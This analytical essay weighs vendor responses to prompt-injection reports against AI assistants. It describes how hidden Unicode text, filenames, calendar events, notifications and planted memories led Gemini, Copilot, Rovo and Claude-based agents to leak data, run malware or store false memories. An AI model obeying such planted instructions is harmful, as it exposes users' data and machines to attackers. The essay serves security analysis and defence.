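Vendors have a good precedent for calling an attack social engineering. When a fraudster lies in an email, people don't report a vulnerability in the mail program, because the program delivered the message as it should. Similarly, if the visible text of an email falsely claims that a bank has frozen the reader's account, an accurate summary will mention the claim. Google cannot promise that every email Gemini summarises is true, and a summary that left out false statements would often be less useful to someone trying to spot a fraud.

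The comparison with social engineering fails when the assistant adds to the message or changes who is speaking. A human secretary reading the same screen as the user would tell her that an unknown sender claims her password is no longer safe, and would identify the real organiser of the meeting. In the demonstrations, Gemini presented the warning as its own and did not identify the real organiser, so its output was wrong even as a summary.

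Security teams do take responsibility for some attacks that depend on deceiving the user. Browser makers fix bugs that let a website display a false address in the address bar, because showing users which site they are on is part of the browser's job. They do this even though such a bug harms nobody until someone trusts the address. Microsoft fixed Reprompt even though the victim had to click a link. Google itself pays for some phishing reports. According to SecurityWeek's *Google Offers Up to $20,000 in New AI Bug Bounty Program*, a programme announced in October 2025 covers phishing through web code that an attacker plants on a Google-branded site, where it persists and reaches other users. A false warning in a Gemini summary also relies on Google's name, but it appears in one recipient's summary and doesn't stay on a site for everyone to see.

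Google (2023) put out of scope the use of an AI product to do harm that other tools already allow. An attacker can send a false warning without Gemini, which is a reason to apply this rule. But Google's examples, such as asking a harmful question whose answer is already online, concern people who misuse the product themselves, whereas the Gemini user in these attacks is the victim. The rule also supports Google's position only if an ordinary email would have been about as convincing.

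Google's *Abuse Vulnerability Reward Program Rules* distinguish a security vulnerability, which requires a fix, from an "abuse risk", which is often inherent to a useful feature and calls for protections against exploitation at scale. Under that distinction, Google could have denied that FireTail had found a vulnerability and still added a filter, so saying that something isn't a security bug does not by itself justify leaving it alone.

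### What the rivals' resistance shows

ChatGPT, Copilot and Claude resisted the hidden characters, so some defence was feasible in autumn 2025. Tom's Guide reports that their makers use input sanitisation, which means cleaning up text before the model receives it. In this case the software could delete the invisible characters. BGR quotes Amazon's security engineers, who recommend treating such protections as fundamental in critical AI applications.

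The three products had once been vulnerable. Language Log's *Invisible text via Unicode tag characters* quotes the researcher Joseph Thacker, who was astonished that GPT-4 and Claude Opus could understand the hidden text, and cites an August 2024 news report that Microsoft had fixed the problem in Copilot. The defence also seems to depend partly on the application. In Embrace The Red's *Sneaking Invisible Instructions by Developers in Windsurf*, Rehberger got Claude Sonnet 3.7 to follow hidden text inside Windsurf, another company's coding tool. In 2026, Embrace The Red's *Scary Agent Skills* still listed Claude, along with Gemini and Grok, among the models known to interpret such characters as instructions.

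FireTail's comparison is therefore mainly between products. That makes it more awkward for Google in one respect, because Google would not need to retrain Gemini to clean the text that its own calendar and mail send to the model. Protecting every outside application built on Gemini would require changing the model or its API, the connection through which other developers' software uses the model.

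A competitor's filter does not prove that lacking one is a vulnerability, since companies often add protections against risks that they don't classify as vulnerabilities. The filter does make it hard to argue that nothing could be done, but Google argued instead, in its quoted reply, that doing something would not help.

### What a filter costs and what it prevents

Microsoft researchers wrote a rule that flagged any email containing a tag character, but it kept catching legitimate mail because the flag emojis of England, Scotland and Wales use these characters. The Welsh flag, for example, is a black flag followed by invisible letters spelling "gbwls" and a closing mark, so a filter that deletes every tag character would turn it into a plain black flag. After Microsoft excluded the three flags from its rule, most of the remaining hits came from mail gateways, mailbox providers and researchers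 passing test messages around. Filtering this one set of characters therefore has almost no drawbacks, and Microsoft now recommends stripping or normalising them before an AI assistant takes in email.

Google's claim that a fix wouldn't protect users is better supported, because attackers have other ways to hide text, such as the white lettering used in existing attacks on email summaries. Embrace The Red's *Sneaky Bits* describes other invisible characters that can carry a message, though models are less likely to read these directly, and the attacker may have to include instructions for decoding them.

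FireTail's *Peek-A-Boo! 🫣 Emoji Smuggling and Modern LLMs* (2026) tested a method of this kind by hiding text behind an emoji, in characters that normally control how a symbol looks. Gemini complied with the hidden command, and so did Grok on the second attempt, while Meta's assistant, ChatGPT, DeepSeek and Claude did not. But Gemini could not decode the text unaided, so the tester supplied the decoding rule in the prompt and also claimed to be in a hurry for a meeting. FireTail stresses that a human reviewer would see only a harmless emoji, which is not quite right if the decoding rule is visible beside it. The post ends by offering a trial of FireTail's own detection product.

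The emoji result supports filtering tag characters more than FireTail's whack-a-mole comparison suggests. The filter doesn't end the problem, but it makes attacks harder by pushing attackers from text Gemini reads unaided to text that needs an explanation. DeepSeek was vulnerable to the original technique but not to this one, so one test of hidden text is a poor guide to the next.

Criminals have since used the characters on a large scale, though for another purpose. A phishing campaign offering business loans put an invisible character in the middle of words such as "funding" so that mail filters would not recognise them. Microsoft's rule fired on roughly 21,000 messages on 8 February 2026 and on more than 1.3 million the next day. The campaign sent up to 2.37 million such messages on a weekday and kept up high volumes until the middle of May. Microsoft's researchers found no instructions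 for an AI assistant in the sample they examined.

This evidence only partly supports Google's position. The criminals who adopted the characters used them for ordinary phishing, which is what Google said the attack amounts to. But deleting the characters can help mail filters as well as AI assistants, because it restores the word "funding" for a filter to read. The extra protection may be small, since Microsoft says that over 99% of the messages triggered other defences, such as checks on the sender's reputation, that did not depend on spotting the characters.

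### Google's answers before and after FireTail

Google had given a different answer to an earlier report. Rehberger told the company on 22 February 2024 that Gemini models responded to hidden instructions, and he says that Google accepted this as a valid bug and passed it to the product team. He reported the attack on Jules on 26 May 2025, and it still worked on 15 August, about a month before FireTail wrote to Google. Google may have answered differently because it judged Rehberger's 2024 report by the model's behaviour and FireTail's by the demonstrated harm. If so, the refusal to FireTail did not withdraw the earlier finding of a bug.

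The behaviour continued after the dispute. In November 2025, Embrace The Red's *Antigravity Grounded! Security Vulnerabilities in Google's Latest IDE* examined Google's new program for writing code. Rehberger found that Gemini 3 followed invisible instructions even better than earlier versions, and that Google had not addressed the weakness in the model or its API. Google had begun publishing a list of Antigravity's known issues and said its team was working on fixes. In Rehberger's demonstration, hidden text in a file caused the program to download and run malware. By default, Antigravity let the model decide which commands were safe to run without asking the developer, so the attacker did not need to deceive the developer with a false message.

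## Unusual settings, default settings and user consent

Rehberger's attack on Antigravity worked with the program's default settings, so Google had little basis for objecting that his setup was unusual. Other vendors can make that objection because an assistant's abilities depend on which tools, data and permissions someone has enabled, as Smith of BeyondTrust noted about GrafanaGhost. But "unusual configuration" covers several different situations, and in some of them the objection is weak.

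A default setting is one that customers have unless they change it. A recommended setting is one that the vendor's documentation or advertising encourages. "Common" and "rare" describe how many customers have a setting, whoever chose it. Products also ask users to approve some settings. These categories overlap, since a setting that requires approval can still be common if nearly every customer approves it.

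| The attack needs | What "unusual configuration" proves | Figure that would support it | Who holds the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| A default setting | Almost nothing | Share of customers who have changed the default | The vendor, if it hosts the service |
| A recommended setting | Little, because the vendor helped to spread it | Share who ignored the recommendation | The vendor, if it hosts the service |
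| A common setting | Nothing, because the claim is false | None could | The vendor, and partly its customers |
| A rare setting | Few customers are exposed, though those few are still at risk | Share with every required setting at once | The vendor, or possibly nobody if customers run the software themselves |
| A setting the user approved | Somebody made a choice, which matters if the request explained the risk | Share who approved, and share who understood | The vendor for approvals; only a user study could measure understanding |

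Most attacks need several settings at once, so outsiders find it hard to estimate how many customers are exposed. Suppose an attack needs three settings and half of a vendor's customers have each one. If customers choose the settings independently, one in eight is exposed. If the same customers switch on all three, half are exposed. Companies keen on AI features probably switch on several, so multiplying the shares is likely to underestimate exposure.

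Under CVSS 3.0, a rare configuration lowered an attack's severity score, because scorers rated attack complexity High when a flaw was exploitable only in a certain configuration. Since version 3.1, as the software company Oracle explains, scorers have assumed that the system is in that configuration, so the same flaw scores higher. The assumption doesn't cover unreasonable configurations, such as those that disable security features or contradict the vendor's documented guidance. Objecting that a configuration is rare is therefore mainly a claim about how many customers are at risk.

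### Copilot Chat and the "trust" button

GitHub Copilot Chat is an AI assistant for programmers in Visual Studio Code (VS Code), Microsoft's code editor. In agent mode it can edit files and run commands. In Tenable's *Github Copilot Chat Prompt Injection via Filename*, the attacker plants a file in a project that the victim later downloads. VS Code included the names of the project's files in its prompt to the model, and Tenable gave one file a name that the model treated as an instruction. When the user typed anything, even a greeting, Copilot opened the file, followed the instructions in it and ran a script that sent data to an outside server.

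Tenable acknowledged that the attack didn't succeed every time and that some steps needed the user's approval. It argued that people working in agent mode may approve steps quickly without fully understanding them, and that running a setup script is normal in many projects. The attacker could also use web requests instead of a script, but had to balance the number of planted files against the number of approvals needed from the victim.

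On 3 October 2025 Microsoft told Tenable that it did not consider this a security vulnerability, because the behaviour matched the intended design of a feature called Workspace Trust. Tenable reproduced the attack on 20 October. Two days later Microsoft said it was sharing the data with its engineers, but Tenable's advisory states that no fix will be released.

Microsoft introduced Workspace Trust in Visual Studio Code in June 2021 to stop a stranger's project from running code automatically. When a user opened a folder, a dialog asked whether they trusted the people who wrote its files, according to Visual Studio Magazine's *VS Code's 'Workspace Trust' Can Restrict Automatic Code Execution* (2021). A user who says no gets Restricted Mode, which now also disables AI agents, as Microsoft explains in Visual Studio Code's *Workspace Trust*.

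There is a good argument for Microsoft's position. A malicious project doesn't need an AI assistant to do harm, because once the user trusts the folder, its tasks and settings can run programs with the user's own access. An attacker who controls the whole project therefore gains little by planting text for Copilot. Tenable's file name was also in plain English, so a user who looked through the project before trusting it might well have noticed it.

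The argument is weaker when the attacker controls only some of the text in an honest project. Maintainers who carefully review every line of code from outsiders may pay less attention to a document or a file name. Microsoft's own *Secure development with AI in VS Code* advises that trusting a publisher "doesn't establish that every tool result is safe".

#### What the user agreed to

The 2021 VS Code dialog asked whether the user trusted the people who wrote the files in a folder. A user who answered yes could reasonably expect the project's code to run, and one who has read the current documentation would also expect agents to work in the folder. Neither has agreed to let Copilot follow instructions in a file name. VS Code also keeps a list of trusted folders, so a user may have approved a folder before the editor had any agent. Trust in a parent folder extends to everything inside it, including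 a stranger's project that the user downloads there later.

Users may also click yes out of habit. A developer blogging as dillonhafer (2021) counted 213 items in his projects folder and complained that the prompt was training him to click yes repeatedly when he was only trying to open his own files. Dias (2021) wrote for Microsoft in *Workspace Trust* that many users had been facing the question "Can I trust myself?" since the update. One blogger's irritation is weak evidence about millions of users. Microsoft could supply better evidence if it records how often and how quickly users click yes. If they approve unfamiliar downloads as readily as their own work, their clicks are poor evidence of consent.

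Tenable found a similar flaw in Windsurf, the coding tool in which Rehberger had tested hidden text, and Windsurf also pointed to Workspace Trust. Tenable replied in *Windsurf Prompt Injection via Filename* (2025) that users who decline to trust a folder lose the AI chat, so the assistant can no longer work as one. Once the user had trusted the folder, Windsurf sent data to an outside site without asking for approval. Windsurf called Workspace Trust a partial mitigation and said it was still thinking through a solution, while Microsoft rejected the Copilot report. The Windsurf flaw received a CVE and a CVSS 4.0 score of 4.6. User interaction was marked Active, which lowered the score, but Tenable still counted the flaw as a vulnerability.

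Microsoft's other protections also make it hard to read the click to trust a folder as consent to everything. Visual Studio Code's *August 2025 (version 1.104)* (2025) made the agent ask by default before editing sensitive files, such as those outside the project. The Stack reports that GitHub described a tool for testing local websites that could silently send an authentication token to an outside site. Users must now confirm any file read or write outside the project. INCIBE's *CVE-2025-66389* (2026) lists a later CVE, scored 7.5, for a Copilot version that could read files outside the project without approval. These confirmations and the CVE would be unnecessary if trusting a folder authorised whatever the agent did next.

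In June 2026 Microsoft changed the default so that new folders open in Restricted Mode with a banner, and users can browse the files and then "trust the folder when ready" (GitHub, 2026). This answers dillonhafer's complaint, because users no longer have to decide whether to trust a folder before seeing its files. Anyone who wants to use the agent still has to grant trust, and someone has to inspect the files first. The documentation for Vibe, a coding tool from the AI company Mistral, warns that the trust dialog doesn't analyse the files it lists.

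The June releases also made Autopilot, which lets agents keep working with less supervision, more hands-off. GitHub calls Autopilot a "permission level", but Microsoft's security guide says it controls whether agents keep working and is not the permission level, so a user checking what she has allowed would get two different answers.

### The replica of McKinsey's agent

Companies use Microsoft's Copilot Studio to build AI agents without programming. In October 2024 Microsoft published a video of a customer-service agent that the consulting firm McKinsey had built with it. The agent read requests arriving in an inbox, looked up the customer's history and forwarded each request to a suitable consultant, with no employee involved. In *AgentFlayer*, the security company Zenity Labs describes building a "slimmed-down replica" of the agent.

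The replica kept the features that matter most to an attacker. Any email to the inbox started it, and it could read customer records and send email. Zenity simplified the rest, replacing the several databases McKinsey's agent drew on with Salesforce, a customer-management service, and using a reference file of only about ten rows. According to CX Today's *A Customer Service AI Agent Spits Out Complete Salesforce Records*, the Salesforce account was a sandbox, or test environment.

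Zenity first sent emails that made the agent reveal the names of its data sources and tools. Zenity then sent more emails asking for the contents by name, and the agent replied with the whole reference file and dozens of customer records. Nobody had to click a link or ask the agent a question, so the attack was zero-click in the strictest sense. Zenity reported the flaw on 21 February 2025, and Microsoft confirmed the behaviour in March and issued a fix on 24 April. Microsoft rated the flaw critical and paid $8,000.

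*Copilot Studio Agent Vulnerability to Prompt Injection*, an article on the Microsoft 365 commentary site Office 365 IT Pros, admits to an instinctive suspicion of security researchers' reports because too many exaggerate to promote the company behind them. It takes Zenity's report seriously because Microsoft's security response team did. The article agrees with Zenity that the fix stopped the attack as described and that attackers could find other wording. But it considers stopping employees from building agents an overreaction, and suggests limiting who may build them and checking their work before publication.

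#### Is a replica fair evidence?

The replica is good evidence about Copilot Studio. Microsoft confirmed the behaviour, so the result doesn't depend on how closely Zenity copied McKinsey's agent. The replica is also decent evidence about the agent's design, since any agent that accepts email from strangers, reads private records and sends replies has the abilities the attack used.

Zenity's attack on a replica is much weaker evidence about McKinsey's own agent. A promotional video can't show whether McKinsey restricted the addresses its agent could write to, filtered incoming mail or limited the records available in one request. Any of these could have stopped the theft. Zenity wrote that its work was "no theoretical exercise" because the replica was the same kind of agent that Microsoft had showcased. The similarity is a reason for McKinsey to test its agent, but nobody has publicly shown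 that the original leaked anything.

Microsoft would still have struggled to dismiss the setup as unusual after using it in its own marketing. Zenity advises companies to list the exact addresses that may start an agent, which is sensible for an internal tool but difficult for an inbox that receives mail from new customers. CX Today also repeats Zenity's warning that more than 3,500 public-facing agents were open to similar injections. Assessing the danger of the same theft would require knowing how many of those agents could also read private records and send data out. Microsoft could count them because it runs the platform.

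A copy of a published design is better evidence than an agent that researchers invent. Tenable's *Microsoft Copilot Studio Security Risk* (December 2025) describes a travel-booking agent that leaked credit card details and booked a trip for $0. Petri's *Researchers Discover Major Data-Leak Risk in Microsoft Copilot Studio AI Agents* reports that Tenable built the agent itself and filled it with dummy data. The test shows what can happen when a builder grants overly broad permissions, but not how often real builders do so, because the researchers chose the permissions.

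### Rovo and the web-search switch

Rovo, Atlassian's AI assistant, works across the company's task tracker, Jira, and its document store, Confluence. It is on by default for customers on the Standard, Premium and Enterprise plans. PromptArmor, an AI security firm, tested Rovo with web search switched off for the whole organisation, which is stricter than the default setting.

In PromptArmor's *Atlassian Rovo Exfiltrates Data, Bypassing Controls*, a user uploads a document containing hidden instructions and asks Rovo to organise her Jira tickets. Rovo searches Jira and Confluence, adds the results to the attacker's web address and opens it without needing anyone's approval. The attacker then reads the data in his server's log. PromptArmor explains that the setting for turning off web search leaves Rovo with the tool that opens search results, and that nothing stops this tool from opening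 an address Rovo has composed.

PromptArmor calls the attack on Rovo zero-click. The Hacker News (2026) disputes this because the victim has to give Rovo the file and make a normal request. But people often upload documents from the internet to such assistants, so the attack doesn't require unusual behaviour.

Atlassian could argue that its "web search" switch works as labelled because it controls only which sources Rovo may search, not all outgoing requests, and that administrators who relied on it to keep data inside misunderstood it. The Hacker News found that Atlassian's page on the setting doesn't address requests that the assistant composes itself. Most people who turn off web search would probably expect the assistant to stop contacting unknown websites, so Atlassian would still need to correct the documentation.

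Atlassian does not seem to have made this argument, or any other, in public. PromptArmor reported the problem on 23 May 2026 and received a case number and thanks. It followed up on 4 June and 29 July, heard nothing more, and published on 5 August. Atlassian's silence neither confirms nor refutes the finding, and The Hacker News attributes the bypass to PromptArmor alone, since nobody else had reproduced it. An administrator could check it by switching off web search, asking Rovo to open an address on a server she controls, and looking for the request in the server's log.

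Atlassian did respond to a different Rovo attack, found by Varonis, the firm behind Reprompt, in which a link could load an attacker's instructions into Rovo's chat. Atlassian fixed this on 8 July and paid $6,000. The Hacker News could not establish whether the fix also affected PromptArmor's attack route.

Customers have few other controls. According to Atlassian, organisations can't remove the Rovo apps, though administrators can deactivate their AI features. On a site with several Jira-family apps, Rovo Chat stays available if any of them has Rovo enabled. Rovo has access to Jira and Confluence data from the start, but administrators have to switch on the connectors that give it access to outside services such as Google Drive, so a vendor could fairly say that theft from those services depends on a customer's choice.

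### Claude Desktop Extensions and permission given in advance

Claude Desktop is Anthropic's application for running its AI model Claude on a personal computer. Users can add extensions, small programs that give Claude new tools and run with the user's full access to the machine. In *Claude Desktop Extensions Exposes Over 10,000 Users to Remote Code Execution Vulnerability* (February 2026), the browser-security company LayerX described an attack that combined two extensions. The user asked Claude to check her recent Google Calendar events and "take care of it". One event contained instructions to download and run a program, and Claude passed them to an extension that can execute commands.

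Anthropic declined to fix a zero-click flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, saying that it "falls outside our current threat model", the set of attackers and circumstances that the product is supposed to withstand. A spokesperson said in Infosecurity Magazine's *New Zero-Click Flaw in Claude Desktop Extensions, Anthropic Declines Fix* that the victim must have intentionally installed the tools and given them permission to run without prompts. Anthropic recommended using the same caution with these tools as with any other third-party software.

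LayerX stresses that no confirmation prompt appeared and does not mention a standing permission. Its account and Anthropic's can both be true, because a user who has told Claude to stop asking will see no prompt. If Anthropic is right about the setup, its consent argument is better than Microsoft's about Copilot Chat. Claude's prompt would have shown the user the command just before it ran, whereas Microsoft relies on a question about a folder's authors, which comes long before anyone knows what the agent will do.

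The comparison with third-party software is less convincing. A malicious program does harm because its author wrote it to, but neither extension in LayerX's attack needed to be malicious. The user had allowed one tool to read her calendar and another to run commands, but she had not agreed to let anyone who could put an event in her calendar choose the commands. LayerX's Roy Paz argued that assistants need deep access to be useful, and called for a "shared responsibility" model that sets out who is responsible for each layer of security.

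LayerX says the flaw affects more than 10,000 active users and 50 extensions. The attack works only if a user has connected a calendar, installed an extension that runs commands, and allowed that extension to run without asking. LayerX doesn't say how many users have done all three, and Anthropic has published no figure to support its suggestion that doing so takes deliberate effort.

Paz gave the flaw the maximum score of 10.0 under both CVSS 3.0 and 4.0. Version 3.0 is the one that lowers scores for special configurations, so the effect of Anthropic's objections can be calculated. With every other value at its worst, the scores are:

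| Judgement under CVSS 3.0 | Score |
|---|---|
| No user interaction, low complexity | 10.0 |
| The user's request counts as interaction | 9.6 |
| The required settings make complexity high | 9.0 |
| Both | 8.3 |

Accepting both objections lowers the flaw's rating from Critical to High. Under version 3.1, the settings would lower the score only if the scorer judged the configuration unreasonable, and turning off confirmations before running commands comes close to disabling a security feature. Even then, the objections better support the claim that few people may be exposed than the claim that a flaw this severe needs no repair.

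Anthropic does fix extensions when the mistake is in its own code. BeyondMachines' *Command injection vulnerabilities reported in Claude Desktop extensions enabling Remote Code Execution* describes official extensions that failed to neutralise special characters before running a script, and Anthropic patched them. These two cases suggest that Anthropic accepts responsibility for faulty extensions but leaves users responsible for the combinations they install.

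### Attackers who already have an account

Some attacks depend on access that nobody agreed to give. The prior-access objection is that an attacker who has already taken over an account can do great damage without AI, so an attack that starts there reveals little about the assistant. Microsoft raised this objection in August 2024, after Michael Bargury, a co-founder of Zenity and former Microsoft security architect, demonstrated attacks on Copilot for Microsoft 365 at the Black Hat security conference. According to Fortune (2024), his demonstrations attracted the most attention of the conference's many AI sessions.

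One demonstration showed how an attacker could use Copilot to study a victim's emails and write convincing phishing messages to her contacts in her style. The attacker must first compromise her account, according to Thurrott's *Security Researcher Demos Microsoft Copilot Flaws at Black Hat Conference* (2024). Phillip Misner, Microsoft's head of AI incident detection and response, said the risks were "similar to other post-compromise techniques" and that monitoring and other existing security measures could help stop them.

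The objection is largely right about the phishing demonstration, because someone who controls a mailbox can already read it and write to its owner's contacts. Bargury answered that Copilot is faster, since a hacker might spend days on one good email while Copilot could produce hundreds in minutes. That speed makes a compromised account more damaging, but the intruder still needs to get into it, and protecting the account protects against phishing with or without Copilot.

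The objection covers only part of the presentation. Zenity's *Links and materials for Living off Microsoft Copilot* lists six demonstrations and labels only three post-compromise. In the other three, Copilot searched for sensitive data and leaked it through Bing search results, altered banking details while citing the genuine files, and directed users to a phishing site. Zenity labels these "RCE", the usual abbreviation for remote code execution, which implies an attacker working from outside.

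Misner's comparison also doesn't fully cover one of the three post-compromise demonstrations. According to Zenity, an intruder could use Copilot to bypass controls on sensitive documents and read them "without leaving a trace". If so, the monitoring Misner recommended would lack the record it needs.

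## Attacks that persist in an assistant's memory

An attack on an assistant's memory can persist, meaning that its effect outlasts the conversation in which it began. Changing a password can shut out an intruder who searches a mailbox through Copilot, as in Bargury's demonstrations, but it does not remove a false statement that an attacker has placed in an assistant's memory. Persistence weakens the objection that the user must cooperate, because she may have to make only one mistake. It also makes harm harder to rate, because a small effect can recur in later conversations. Rehberger and Google disagreed over how to rate one such attack in February 2025.

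### How a planted instruction returns

A language model keeps nothing from one conversation to the next, so an assistant with memory saves notes about the user, and its software adds them to the model's input later. OpenAI introduced this feature in ChatGPT in February 2024 and had extended it to free and paying users by September, according to The Hacker News' *Spyware via Memory Function* (2024). Gemini's memory means users don't have to repeat details such as their age or workplace, according to Techzine's *A new hack corrupts Gemini's long-term memory*. Assistants can also store standing instructions, such as a request to cite sources in research summaries.

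A planted entry reaches the model in the same way as the user's real preferences. In *From Untrusted Input to Trusted Memory*, Dash, Ge and colleagues (2026) distinguish four ways an agent comes to save something. Someone may explicitly tell it to remember a fact, its operator may have given it a general rule to save whatever seems useful, it may summarize a conversation that has grown too long, or it may record how it completed a task so that it can repeat the method. In the last three cases, the model judges what is worth saving, so a web page can plant a false fact just by stating it plausibly. This worked in 64.50% of tests on HERMES, an agent that saves freely, and in 8.33% on OpenClaw, which saves more sparingly.

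Some assistants also run scheduled actions, which are tasks that repeat at set times without a new request. If an attacker plants one, every later run is strictly zero-click, even if the initial attack required the user to do something.

In *MemoryDojo*, Yang, Bullwinkel and colleagues (2026) measured how often a single planted instruction affected an agent's later sessions. They added it to one tool result, then gave the agent a series of ordinary tasks, each in a new session, with no further action by the attacker. With a plain instruction, the agent did what the attacker wanted in at least one later session in 15% to 46% of runs, depending on which of five open-source memory systems it used. When another model reworded the instruction to suit each system, the range was 30% to 71%.

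The effect weakened when the memory already held about fifty sessions of harmless conversation, because the system had more entries it could retrieve instead of the planted one. Demonstrations on a researcher's own account may therefore overstate the effect, since the account may hold few other memories. The tests did not include ChatGPT's or Gemini's own memory, so the percentages are not estimates for either product.

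### Delayed triggering

Google had foreseen that attackers would use planted text to trigger Gemini's tools. In November 2023, when Gemini was still called Bard, Rehberger found that after it read outside content, it would not open a user's mail or documents in the same turn. According to Embrace The Red's *Google Gemini*, the restriction ended with that turn.

An attacker could therefore delay the instruction. When the user asks for a summary, the planted text adds an instruction for Gemini to use a tool once the user makes her next request or gives some common reply. Gemini then treats her ordinary message as permission. Rehberger calls this delayed tool invocation. In his 2023 test, an email caused Gemini to fetch a document from his Google Drive when he asked his next question. He considered the impact limited because Google had already closed a route for sending such data out, but warned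 that it would be high if there were a new route or a tool that could write data.

Dash and colleagues tested instructions that take effect only after a common affirmative reply. These entered memory in 67.89% of cases on OpenClaw and 76.00% on HERMES, compared with 18.25% and 42.67% for instructions that told the agent to save something immediately. On OpenClaw, only 13.79% of the stored entries influenced a related request in a later session, so the whole attack worked about 9% of the time (0.6789 × 0.1379). On HERMES, which loads its memory at the start of every session, it worked about 70% of the time.

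Both figures come from one model, GPT-OSS-120B. For email and web pages, the researchers also gave the agent labelled text instead of letting it fetch the content itself.

### Google's "Low/Low" rating

By the time Rehberger returned to Gemini, Google had added a memory for subscribers to its paid tier, Gemini Advanced. In Embrace The Red's *Hacking Gemini's Memory with Prompt Injection and Delayed Tool Invocation*, he demonstrated an attack by uploading a document about Albert Einstein and asking for a summary. Hidden text caused Gemini to end the summary by offering to tell him more. When he said yes, Gemini saved several false details about him, including that he was 102 years old and thought the earth was flat.

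Rehberger reported this in December 2024. Google classed it as an abuse risk, the category its rules separate from security vulnerabilities, and rated both likelihood and impact as low. Slashdot's *New Hack Uses Prompt Injection To Corrupt Gemini's Long-Term Memory* reproduces the statement Google gave to the technology site Ars Technica, which offered three reasons:

- The attack relied on phishing, or on otherwise tricking the user into summarising a malicious document and then triggering the planted material.
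- Gemini's memory has limited impact on a user session.
- The attack was not "a scalable, specific vector of abuse".

Rehberger conceded much of the first point. He himself described the attack as a form of social engineering, although he thought it was probably not difficult to get someone to continue a conversation. He disagreed mainly about impact. Even if such attacks are rare, he wrote, the effect on one person can be significant, because an assistant might withhold information or give false information because of a planted memory.

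Google and Rehberger disagreed partly because Google was estimating the risk across all its users, while Rehberger was describing what could happen to one of them. Both can be right, but Google's reason for rating the impact low is weak because it considers the effect on a single session, and memory is meant to carry over to many. Yang and colleagues' results for well-filled memories illustrate the difference. With a memory system called Memora, the planted instruction took effect in only 5.32% of later tasks, but 45.16% of runs included at least one such task.

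Google could have defended its rating better by pointing out that Gemini displays a notice when it saves a memory, with a link to the page where users can review what it has stored. A planted entry therefore lasts only until the user notices and deletes it. Rehberger acknowledged this and added that many people might ignore the notice. The notice appears after Gemini has saved the entry, and it helps only users who recognise the entry as false. Most people would spot a claim that they are 102, but they might well overlook an entry naming a particular company as a reliable source.

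The effect of a planted memory also depends on the rest of the product. In May 2024 Rehberger reported that he could plant false memories in ChatGPT, and OpenAI closed the report as a model safety issue rather than a security concern, according to Embrace The Red's *Spyware Injection Into Your ChatGPT's Long-Term Memory (SpAIware)*. In June he sent a demonstration in which a planted memory made ChatGPT's macOS app send everything the user typed, and every reply, to an outside server, including in future conversations. OpenAI released a fix in September, which Techzine reports blocked the exfiltration route but did not address the underlying deception.

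Radware's *ZombieAgent* describes another demonstration on ChatGPT. After the user shares a file, the assistant leaks sensitive data before answering each later question. A memory entry can therefore do serious damage when the assistant has a way to send data out. Rehberger's memory attack on Gemini had no such route, which supports Google's low impact rating for it. But a later change elsewhere in Gemini could make the same attack much worse.

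### Companies that wanted assistants to remember them

A year after Google called Rehberger's attack unscalable, Microsoft (2026) reported that ordinary businesses were trying to plant promotional entries in assistants' memories, a practice it calls AI recommendation poisoning. Over 60 days, its researchers reviewed AI-related web addresses in email traffic and found 50 distinct prompts that attempted this, from 31 companies in more than a dozen industries, including health and finance.

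The companies put the prompts behind "Summarize with AI" buttons and share links. As in Reprompt, the link opened a genuine assistant with a request already filled in. The request contained instructions to summarize the page and to remember the company, typically as a trusted source for future answers. According to Microsoft, every case involved a real business rather than criminals, and one of the businesses was a security vendor. Microsoft traced the trend to free tools, including a ready-made code package, that their makers advertise as a way to build a "presence in AI memory".

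This is good evidence that memory attacks can scale. A company can write a button once and use it on every visitor, and a lasting bias is worth having even if it changes only a few answers, just as an advertisement can be profitable when most people ignore it. Persistence makes the technique attractive to marketers, since a recommendation that disappeared with the conversation would be worth very little.

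Microsoft's report undermines the assumption that nobody would find a way to plant memories in bulk, but it doesn't directly refute Google's narrower statement, which concerned a document that the user uploads and then discusses. The companies used a link that submits the attacker's text as the user's own request, so they didn't need delayed triggering. Microsoft also says that companies have targeted every major AI platform, but its examples of links that carry a prompt are for Copilot, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok, not Gemini. Its suggested searches for security teams do include Gemini's address.

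Microsoft counted attempts but did not report how many people clicked, how many assistants saved the entry or how many recommendations changed as a result. It says that effectiveness varied between assistants and over time, and that in several cases it could no longer reproduce behaviour that others had reported in Copilot. The figure of 50 could overstate or understate the scale of the attacks, because one prompt may have gone to thousands of people or to a handful, and a review of email would miss buttons that people found while browsing.

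The severe harms in Microsoft's report are invented examples. In one, a finance chief commits millions to a supplier because of a button clicked weeks earlier. In another, a small business invests its reserves in cryptocurrency on a poisoned assistant's advice and goes out of business. Microsoft labels the first hypothetical and the second an illustration, yet it follows the finance chief's story with the sentence "This isn't a thought experiment." The attempts to plant recommendations were real, but Microsoft identified nobody who had lost money.

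Microsoft also claims that users who suspected a problem "wouldn't know how to check or fix it", although it explains in the same report which menu lists Copilot users' saved memories and how to delete them. Like Google's notice, that menu limits how long a planted entry lasts. Neither company has published how many people use these controls.

### SafeBreach's route to Gemini's memory

Researchers from SafeBreach, a security company, attacked Gemini through calendar invitations in "Invitation Is All You Need", and Google then strengthened Gemini's defences. SafeBreach now says the attack did not manage to save anything to long-term memory, although the paper's abstract, by Nassi, Cohen and Yair, lists "Permanent Memory Poisoning" among its threat classes. In June 2026, SafeBreach's *Gemini's Secret Affair* described a way past the new defences that did save to long-term memory.

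The attacker planted text in a message notification, which could come from WhatsApp, Slack, SMS or any other app that sends notifications. The user then asked Gemini's voice assistant to read out her notifications. Ordinary delayed triggering now failed in every attempt. SafeBreach's researcher inferred that a new check compared the user's reply with Gemini's last output, so that a "yes" authorised an action only if Gemini had just asked about it.

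He bypassed this check by having Gemini ask for permission in a form the user would not notice, next to a harmless question. When she answered the question, her reply also counted as consent to the hidden request. Gemini then saved a false name for her. He used the same method to create a recurring task that read her recent messages every day at 8 p.m.

The attacker needs only a way to send the victim a message, so this attack is easier to repeat on many people than Rehberger's, which requires persuading someone to upload a document. The victim must still ask Gemini about her notifications and answer a question, but SafeBreach points out that people tend to do this aloud while driving or otherwise busy. A notice on the phone's screen, the best argument for Google's rating in 2025, is much less useful to someone who isn't looking at it. SafeBreach doesn't mention whether such a notice appeared.

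The demonstrated effects on memory were mild. A wrong name is a nuisance, and SafeBreach does not describe the daily task sending messages to an attacker. The task could still be dangerous, because an assistant that reads incoming messages every evening would give an attacker a new chance each day to plant text in one. SafeBreach adds that Gemini's memory is shared across the user's account, so an entry planted through her phone could influence Gemini on her computer or smart speaker. SafeBreach reported no attack on a real victim.

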